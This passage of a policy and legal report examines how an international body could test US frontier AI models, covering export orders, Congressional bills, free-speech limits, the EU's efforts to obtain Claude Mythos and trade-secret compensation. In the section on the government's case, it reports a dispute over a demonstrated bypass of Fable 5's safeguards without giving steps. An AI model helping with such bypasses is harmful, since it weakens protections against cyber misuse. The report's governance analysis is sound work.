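The administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer from the public record, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company could no longer consent to an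 international test on its own.

Even if the framework allows sharing, a foreign evaluator would get access later than the US government. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the order as giving Washington an exclusive preview before everyone else. An international evaluator would most likely get access by becoming a trusted partner, which would need the agreement of both the developer and the US government. The NSA would also be an awkward partner for a body that has to report to several governments, because the NSA's benchmark is secret. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Congress should give CAISI the lead in evaluation. That would probably make results easier to share.

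### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said the company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI wrote that it had told the government they were participating. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

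No statute required OpenAI to wait, but the request came two weeks after the export order against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argues that the order was an implicit threat to every other developer. On that view, the framework is voluntary in name only. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, adds that the framework puts pressure on developers even without a threat. A developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government, which also helps decide which companies get early access.

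Before the GPT-5.6 launch, Just Security offered a different explanation. The largest developers may want an arrangement like this because they help write its rules and can present themselves as responsible, while smaller competitors struggle to get in. An OpenAI executive had told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, so it was hardly reluctant to be tested, although it may prefer a published law to a private request.

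Both explanations could be true of OpenAI. No public evidence shows that officials threatened the company directly, but Altman's message shows that it would have launched more widely if left alone. The fairest description is that OpenAI agreed under pressure from a government that had just shown what it could do to a rival. An international evaluator could not count on similar cooperation, because the pressure came from the company's home state. Without export controls to impose or contracts to award, the evaluator would have much less leverage.

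### Powers the president already has

A president who wanted to make testing compulsory without new legislation would probably look first to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to subpoena information and to inspect a company's records, premises and property. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used the act to require developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their own safety tests. Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office.

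Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report test results but not to let officials run the model. The government could argue that a model is property and that testing it is inspection, but section 705 of the Defense Production Act is an information-gathering power, and no court has interpreted it that broadly. The $10,000 fine for wilful refusal is small for a company, though individuals can be imprisoned for up to a year. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them.

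The act is a poor basis for international testing. If a company asks for confidentiality, the government cannot disclose what it obtained under section 705 unless the president determines that secrecy would be contrary to the national defence. A president might make that finding for a close ally, but seems very unlikely to make it for an evaluator with Chinese staff.

The other candidate is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions. An essay in the Harvard Law Review finds that export rules fit AI models awkwardly and considers sanctions law as an alternative. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest, and can demand information about them. This power could support a ban on serving foreign customers with models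 that had not passed a test, and the president could in theory accept an international evaluator's test. But the ban would not cover a model that an American company used only at home. The act also exempts "informational materials", and developers would argue that both a model's weights and its answers qualify.

The U.S. Supreme Court has also made it harder to interpret the act broadly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that the power to "regulate" imports under the act does not include the power to impose tariffs. The act's text offers even less direct support for compulsory model testing than for tariffs.

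### Bills and drafts before Congress

The strongest of the bills is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over what the department requested, including code, training data and model weights. They could not deploy a covered system without complying. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day, about 20 times the maximum for refusing a chemical inspection.

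The bill gives these powers to the Secretary of Energy, not to any foreign or international body. Much of the testing would be classified, which would exclude most foreign staff. The department could run an international evaluator's tests and report the results if another law or a treaty provided for that. The evaluator would then depend on the department's report, much as it would depend on national institutes under the outline by Scholefield and colleagues.

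The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with frontier AI and the president's power over it. The center wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. That power would apply to a model's release, which a government can stop without learning much about the model. Given how narrowly the Supreme Court read the statute in *Bond*, either bill would need a separate clause naming an international evaluator and defining its access.

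Anthropic's own proposal is more lenient toward developers. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The absence of licensing might allow a developer to use a foreign evaluator, but it would not let the evaluator compel a developer to do so.

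Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for more than the leaked bill contains. In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model after a third-party assessment, with protections against political favouritism. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law with mandatory outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. This outline comes closest to what an international evaluator would need, because outside evaluators would already have access to the laboratories. Congress could add an international body to the list of approved evaluators, but the outline is for an American law, and the US government would decide which evaluators to admit.

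Congress could build on the June order if it chose to make review mandatory. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order rules out mandatory review but creates the benchmark such a review would need.

### The need for clear authority from Congress

Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a president who imposed a permit system for AI without a plausible statutory basis. The relevant rule is the major-questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic or political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power generation away from coal under an old and little-used provision of the Clean Air Act.

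Compulsory testing of every frontier model under section 705 of the Defense Production Act would look similar, because it would use an old provision to support a new system of control over a huge industry. A demand for information about one model after a serious incident would be much easier to defend. The doctrine is less of an obstacle in emergencies than in the routine testing that most of the draft treaties call for.

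A clear statute removes this objection, but ratifying a treaty that is not self-executing does not. The statute would also have to deal with changes to the tests. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that decisions the parties to the Montreal Protocol had made after ratification, about a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, were international commitments but not law that American courts could enforce. This was partly because letting an international body make domestic law would raise serious constitutional problems. An American agency should therefore have to adopt any new test an international evaluator added before the test could bind any developer.

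### The free speech objection

Developers could challenge even a clear statute under the First Amendment. Federal appeals courts have held that source code can be protected speech, and developers would argue that model weights are too. The comparison is imperfect because people read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, while nobody reads billions of learned numbers. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code was speech but allowed the government to restrict what the code did when someone ran it. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

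The best-known protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short fixed period, to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and to carry the burden of proof. Applied to AI, this would rule out a law that kept a model off the market until an international evaluator was satisfied but set the evaluator no deadline. Such a law would be legally safer with a time limit, after which the government had to persuade a judge.

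A requirement that developers give testers confidential access is much easier to defend if release doesn't depend on the result, because it then stops nobody from publishing. The free-speech objection is strongest when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, which most resembles publishing a text. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

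A testing law could be harder to defend in court if it covered a model's political opinions or required developers to write explanations. A test of political opinions would invite a challenge that the government might well lose, since such a test, unlike one of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, does not concern a dangerous ability. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they treated categories such as hate speech. A developer could cite that case against a duty to publish its views on its model's risks, but the case would be less useful against a duty to give testers technical facts in private.

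Informal government pressure also raises a free-speech issue. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A developer that regretted holding back a model could bring such a claim, but it would have to prove that officials threatened it and persuade the court that releasing the model was speech. It would also have to be willing to sue a government that buys its products and controls its exports.

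### What an international scheme could get by consent

Britain's institute is the best evidence that consent can work across borders. It tests models from companies it has no power over, and they cooperate because they get expert testing and some credibility. An international evaluator with good staff could offer the same. It could probably get API access before release, versions of models with reduced safeguards, and sometimes permission to work under supervision on the developer's premises.

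An international evaluator that relied on company consent could not learn much about a developer that stayed out. This is a more serious problem for a group of rival states than for Britain, because each state would most want to see the models of the company least willing to show them. The evaluator also could not find a model that a participating company kept to itself, or make a company act on a bad result. The companies would choose what to submit and when, and a company in a hurry to release would have good reason to submit late.

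A binding contract between the company and the evaluator, which CAISI's agreements seem to avoid, could fix some of these problems. The contract could send disputes to arbitration and set in advance the damages for refusing a test. Courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 convention, so the evaluator would not need a treaty-implementing statute to collect the money. It might still have trouble getting the model, since a court could hesitate to enforce an award that ordered a company to open its systems to foreigners.

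The terms on withdrawal matter most, because a company is most likely to leave when it has something to hide. Under the CAISI agreements, a company can leave immediately. An international contract could require six months' notice, which is longer than most tests take, and still require the company to submit any model whose training began before it gave notice. The evaluator should be free to finish any test already under way and to tell all member states immediately that the company is leaving. The company would want the evaluator to delete its data and to keep its information confidential after the contract ends.

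The contract should also cover what happens if the home state forbids access. A company cannot be expected to break its own country's law, so the contract would have to excuse it from paying damages in that case. But the contract could require the company to tell the evaluator that a government order was the reason, if the order allowed this. The other states would then know whether to take the matter up with the company or with its government.

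## The EU's request for Claude Mythos and the US export order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026, the European Commission asked Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos. The Commission could not compel it to provide access because its powers under the AI Act did not begin until 2 August. For weeks it was unclear whether the company or the US government was holding the model back. On 12 June the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access without a licence, so for a while it was clear that the government was blocking access.

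### Weeks of requests

Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Because the model was so good at finding security flaws, the company at first gave it only to a group of vetted organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. They were to use it to fix weaknesses in their own systems. Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the first testers outside the United States, but the EU's institutions had no access.

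On 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee that her office had talked to Anthropic but had not gained access to Mythos, IAPP reported. Anthropic had declined an invitation to discuss the model with the committee, citing short notice. That month, 30 members of Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They wanted ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to the model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

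OpenAI took advantage of the dispute. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the company's side of the discussions, wrote to the Commission offering access to a model that could also find and exploit security flaws. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA later received a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber. The offer was good publicity, but it also suggests that OpenAI did not think American law prevented it from providing access.

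Anthropic held that Washington had to clear any access for foreign governments first, according to Quartz, citing CNBC. Quartz also cites a Bloomberg report that Washington had blocked, on national security grounds, at least some of Anthropic's earlier attempts to widen the programme. But no export control applied to access to Anthropic's models before 12 June, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The need for clearance in May therefore probably came from informal pressure or Anthropic's own caution. The British institute did have access, so Washington had either approved it or not insisted on approving it.

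Commission officials went to San Francisco in late May to press the EU's request for Mythos. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) cites unnamed people who gave the date as 28 May, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* gives 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

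A source close to the talks told Pisonero Hernández (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*) that the two sides still had to agree on terms and on secure access arrangements in Europe. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, publicly welcomed only "potential future access". An ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have the model.

### The order and its reversal

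Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It covered two new models: Mythos 5, a newer version of the model the Commission had asked about, and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report based on Bloomberg's copy of the letter. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

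The ban applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the episode a misunderstanding and objected that the order had not come from a transparent process set out in a statute.

The order most likely blocked an offer to ENISA and did not interrupt any testing. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the agency among the bodies that the order cut off, but the ENISA official's statement from early June is better evidence.

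European governments then had to negotiate with Washington instead of Anthropic. Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*), and the Commission held talks with the White House. Britain reportedly asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", despite its earlier access.

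On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. The new letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in Annex A, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. All the listed organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the original order.

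The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to add international partners.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September. Regnier confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Techzine reports that ENISA may use the model only for defence and does not have the newer Mythos 5.1. An unnamed insider said the British institute had not received 5.1 either. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing, and safeguards can change the results.

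The process took five months from the April announcement. By contrast, ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because Mythos has never been generally available.

### What the company refused and what the state forbade

| Period in 2026 | Obstacle to EU access | Who was responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
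| April to late May | Anthropic did not give access | Anthropic, perhaps under pressure from Washington | Sioli confirmed in public that the EU had no access; Washington's role rests on press reports |
| 1 to 12 June | No agreement yet on terms and security | Anthropic and the EU | Unnamed sources described the offer; Regnier confirmed only that talks had taken place |
| 12 to 30 June | Export order | The US government | Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's statement |
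| July to early September | Mythos 5 open only to approved American organisations at first | Unclear | Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the government |
| Since 10 September | No access to Mythos 5.1 | Unclear | Regnier confirmed that ENISA lacked it, without a public explanation |

Anthropic does not seem to have refused the EU outright. It declined a hearing, but it held talks, which made no progress for weeks, and then made an offer, though it had no legal duty to do either. The US government imposed the clear prohibition, which lasted 18 days.

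The periods before and after the order are harder to judge, because the US government may have had a veto with no basis in any published rule. An international evaluator would have trouble challenging such a veto, because press reports based on unnamed sources would be weak evidence that the government had told the company to refuse.

If the order had still been in force when the Commission's powers began, Anthropic could have faced conflicting legal demands. The Commission could have fined it for withholding a model, while individuals who wilfully violate American export law can be imprisoned for up to 20 years. A company in that position would almost certainly obey its home government. The Commission would then have to decide whether a fine was proportionate when the company could not comply without breaking American law.

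### Access for cyber defence is not access for evaluation

ENISA's agreement does not show that an international evaluator could get what it needs. A cybersecurity agency uses a model like Mythos to find and repair flaws in Europe's own software. An evaluator tests what the model could do for an attacker and whether its safeguards hold, which requires asking it to do harmful things in a controlled setting. Terms that allow only defensive use could rule out many of those tests, depending on their wording, which neither side has published. An evaluator may also need the developer's training records and the right to report its findings to other governments, which a defender has little need for.

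The EU is planning separately for using advanced AI in cybersecurity and for evaluating it. The European Commission is working with ENISA on a "blueprint" for giving European organisations access to advanced AI for cybersecurity, and ENISA is helping to build a secure testing platform. In July, Sioli told members of the Parliament that the blueprint would be important for choosing the "trusted users", according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. These users are closer to customers than to inspectors. A separate evaluation capacity for the AI Office is due in 2027.

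No public evidence shows that the Commission used its legal power under the AI Act to secure the September agreement, although The Next Web presented the agreement as an early example of the Act at work. The Act may have strengthened the Commission's bargaining position, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. ENISA's findings could still help the regulator. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, ENISA supports the Commission department responsible for digital policy, which includes the AI Office. It is not public whether Anthropic's terms let ENISA pass on its findings for enforcement.

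### The legal basis of the order

BIS, the Commerce Department office that hosts chemical weapons inspectors, also administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Normally, BIS publishes a list of controlled items and companies check whether they need a licence. It can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment.

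BIS has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually to particular customers. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its two legal grounds:

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
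- 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), part of the regulations, allows BIS to require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The letter also covered deemed exports, which are releases of technology or source code to foreign persons. The regulations count each release as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, but an international evaluator staffed entirely by them would still be one, because the term includes foreign governments and international organisations.

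*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might try to control. The model weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect a developer's foreign employees. The government could also control dangerous outputs, since the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Just Security has examined this possibility in a separate article. The third is access to the running model, which the June letter restricted.

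Mayer Brown calls it novel that BIS treated a model itself as a controlled item and API access as a release of that item. The treatment of API access matters more to an international evaluator, because a company might readily agree to such access without expecting export law to apply.

### Objections to the order

The most direct objection comes from BIS's own earlier guidance. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a foreigner use software over a network is not an export if the software and its source code stay where they are. The opinions were still on its website after the order, and the cloud computing industry had relied on them for years.

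The wording of the regulations supports the same reading. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

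The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to remote access. Critics of the order argue that Congress would not need this bill if BIS already had that power. The bill helps their case but does not settle it, because courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

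The regulations do not cover software that its owner has already made widely available. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this exception a plausible way out for Anthropic, since Fable 5 had been on public release. But the argument is weakened by the fact that Anthropic had published access to Fable 5 and not the model itself. A critic who argues that API users never receive the model's technology cannot easily also argue that Anthropic has published that technology to them. The exception is even weaker for Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use.

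The order was also much broader than its second legal ground. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian programmer in Toronto and a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this basis.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned the procedure. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2) requires before it identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first.

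### The government's case

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he named CAISI as the office that assesses such risks (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that there had been no interagency review and said that "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be right for ordinary letters under section 744.22, but it does not fully answer the question about section 4817.

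David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. A trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks compared what the bypass made possible to an operable cyber weapon and described the export control as a last resort.

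Anthropic disputes how serious the problem was. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. The evidence behind the government's assessment is not public, so outsiders can't settle this dispute.

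The government can make the legal argument that controlling only the weights would not address the danger, because a foreign hacker can do damage with a model's answers alone. It could also cite distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Distillation makes API access look a bit more like a transfer of technology, although an evaluator's limited set of tests would be a poor way to copy a frontier model.

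A worldwide order also has a practical justification, since a foreign intelligence service could easily use a front company in a friendly country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis. The government's argument about the danger is therefore reasonable, but its claim that API access is a release is much weaker, and a court that followed BIS's earlier opinions would probably reject it.

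### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government over the order in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic had not sued by then. Legion is an American company with developers in Canada, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legion said in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, had built its platform on the model, and believed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable and its outputs fall under the sanctions-law exemption for "informational materials".

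Legion asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement. A week later the Commerce Department lifted the order, which allowed the government to argue that there was nothing left to decide. Courts sometimes continue a case when the defendant could easily repeat the conduct. To argue that this applies, Legion could quote Kessler's testimony that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if developers do not follow the June executive order.

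Legion also can't rely on the statute that normally lets companies challenge agency decisions in court, because Congress exempted the Export Control Reform Act from it. Legion can still argue that the department acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution, but judges rarely accept the first argument.

No court is publicly known to have decided whether API access to a model is an export. The Commerce Department could therefore make the same claim again, including against a developer that had agreed to an international test.

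### An evaluator with 20 nationalities

Suppose a treaty creates an evaluator with headquarters in Geneva and a small office in San Francisco. Its 20 testers each have a different nationality. The evaluator asks an American developer for API access to a new model, and the developer is under an order with the same wording as the letter of 12 June.

The developer has to apply for the licence because the order is addressed to the developer. The evaluator cannot apply itself, but it can supply the information. The table shows the people and organisations the application would need to cover.

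| Who gets access | Does the developer need a licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator as an organisation | Yes | An international organisation is a foreign person |
| The Chinese tester in Geneva | Yes | The tester is a foreign person abroad |
| The American tester in Geneva | Yes | The order covers every destination outside the United States |
| The Canadian tester in San Francisco, on a work visa | Yes | This is a deemed export to Canada |
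| The Indian tester in San Francisco, a US permanent resident | Not for the tester personally, but probably yes for the test | The tester works for a foreign person |
| The developer's own French engineer in San Francisco, on a work visa, who sets up the test | Yes | This is a deemed export to France |

All 20 testers, including the American, therefore need a licence to cover their work. An all-American team would probably need one too, since it would use the model for a foreign organisation and report back to that organisation.

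The Commerce Department could approve testers of some nationalities and refuse others. If it excluded the Chinese and Russian testers, the evaluator could run the test without them, but China and Russia would have little reason to trust the result. Timing is also a problem, because American rules allow up to 90 days for a decision on an export licence, while the June executive order gives the US government itself at most 30 days of early access.

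Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider controls based on users' nationality. If an evaluator gave each tester a named account and told the developer each person's citizenship and location, the developer could at least apply for a precise licence instead of having to choose between admitting everyone and shutting everyone out.

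If a court ruled that API access is not an export, most of the table would change. The developer could let all 20 testers query the model without a licence. It would probably still need a licence to show foreign testers the weights or unpublished source code.

### What the implementing statute would have to exempt

The letter of 26 June provides a useful pattern, because it named approved organisations and then covered their foreign employees without listing each nationality. Congress could do the same for an international evaluator, but it would have to cover more than the evaluator's staff:

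- **The developer's act of giving access.** The exemption should apply to exports, re-exports, transfers within a country and deemed exports, whether the evaluator uses an API, works on the developer's premises or receives the weights.
- **The evaluator, its staff and its contractors.** Their nationality should not matter once the treaty's procedure has accepted them. A government that objects to an individual should do so before the test, as the United States can with chemical inspectors.
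- **The developer's foreign employees.** They may have to prepare the model and answer the evaluator's questions.
- **The results.** If a dangerous output can be controlled technology, the Commerce Department could block a test report that quotes one. The exemption should let the evaluator send results to the member states, with limits on the most dangerous details.
- **Later orders.** The exemption should override new "is informed" letters and sanctions orders as well as existing rules.

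The last point is the reason to put the exemption in a statute. The Commerce Department can rewrite its own regulations, including the exception for chemical weapons inspectors, but an exemption enacted by Congress would bind the department.

The US government is unlikely to accept an exemption that leaves it no emergency power, and it would have a fair argument for suspending access if a test account leaked or an evaluator's employee turned out to be a spy. Congress could allow a suspension of perhaps two weeks for a specific security problem, after which the government would have to persuade a judge to extend it. Congress should also require the government to tell the evaluator that a suspension is in force. A general power to stop any test on national security grounds would let a president recreate the June order.

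### The unpublished framework

The public still does not know whether the framework the administration completed in August limits sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner raised in October.

Events since August offer only weak evidence about how the framework affects sharing with foreign public bodies. ENISA received both GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 in September, so the framework evidently did not stop all such sharing. But OpenAI had already released Astra, and the US government may have approved ENISA's access to Mythos 5 individually. The lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in Brussels and London is equally consistent with a rule that new models go to American organisations first and with a decision by Anthropic to limit a sensitive model.

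A rule requiring case-by-case approval would be almost as serious as a ban for an international evaluator, because the US government could refuse access without issuing an export order that a customer like Legion could challenge. A developer that signs a testing contract should therefore have to disclose, as far as the law allows, whether it has promised any government a say over foreign access.

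## Trade secrets and compensation when a government compels disclosure

A developer that opens its model to an evaluator may expose its trade secrets. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but does not stop it from compelling the disclosure. Whether model testing counts as a taking depends largely on who would see the secrets and what the government promised the developer beforehand.

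### Why developers depend on secrecy

A company that patents a machine can publish the design and still stop others from copying it. AI developers mostly lack that option. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that model weights lack the human author that American copyright law requires, because a mathematical training process produces them. A patent must define a specific invention and cannot cover an abstract idea, which may rule out patents on new algorithms or model architectures. And most of a developer's lead comes from better data, large computing budgets, good management and technical know-how, which are hard to describe in a patent application.

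Trade secret law protects model weights and know-how, but only while they stay secret. If the weights are leaked onto the public internet, the developer can still sue whoever leaked them, but can no longer enforce the secret against anyone else. According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, AI companies have turned to trade secret suits against competitors and former employees because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other intellectual property rights. An evaluator would need staff with much the same skills, and a rival developer could later hire them.

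### What each form of access would expose

| Access | What the evaluator could learn | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| API access | How the model behaves, including abilities the developer has not announced | Train a cheaper imitation on the answers |
| Testing on the developer's premises | The architecture, training code and records as well | Copy the methods, even from memory |
| Transfer of the weights | The trained model itself | Run, modify or sell the model without paying to train it |

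Even API access can let an outsider copy a model through distillation, and Musser notes that the copy costs far less to train than the original. An outsider may also use well-chosen questions to find out whether the developer trained the model on particular data.

If the model is already on sale, the evaluator learns little that a paying customer could not. American trade secret law lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, although the developer's terms of service may forbid it. Testing an unreleased model exposes more, especially if the developer has reduced its safeguards, because the model's abilities are themselves secret. Learning about them three months before launch would be valuable to a competitor.

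### Pesticide data: *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

The leading American case on government use of trade secrets is about pesticides. Before selling a pesticide, a manufacturer must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data. In 1978, Congress gave companies ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, but otherwise let the EPA use one company's data when considering a later applicant's product. For 15 years after the data were first submitted, the later applicant had to offer to pay the original company, and an arbitrator could set the price. The EPA could also publish most health and safety data, even if this revealed trade secrets. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge blocked these provisions.

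Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property, as Missouri's did. To decide whether the EPA had taken that property, the U.S. Supreme Court used a test named after *Penn Central* (1978), a case about a plan to build an office tower above New York's Grand Central Terminal. Under this test, a court weighs:

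- the character of the government's action;
- its economic impact on the owner;
- how far it interferes with the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations".

Monsanto's expectations were decisive, and they depended on the law in force when it submitted each set of data.

| Date of submission | What the law then promised | Would using or publishing the data be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about health and safety data | No |
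| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets, if the EPA agreed | Yes, unless arbitration fully made up the loss |
| From 1 October 1978 | Secrecy only within the new limits | No |

Under the 1978 rules, Monsanto knew how the EPA might use its data and submitted it anyway to get permission to sell pesticides. Blackmun wrote that such an exchange "can hardly be called a taking". A general criminal law against leaks by federal employees did not amount to a promise of secrecy for data from before 1972. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented in part because she thought that publishing this earlier data would be a taking too.

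Monsanto nevertheless lost its injunction. The Tucker Act allowed it to sue the United States for compensation, so the trial judge had been wrong to block the program. A developer that objected to a federal testing law would normally be in the same position. It could claim compensation afterwards but could not use the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause to refuse the test.

### Cigarette ingredients: *Philip Morris v. Reilly*

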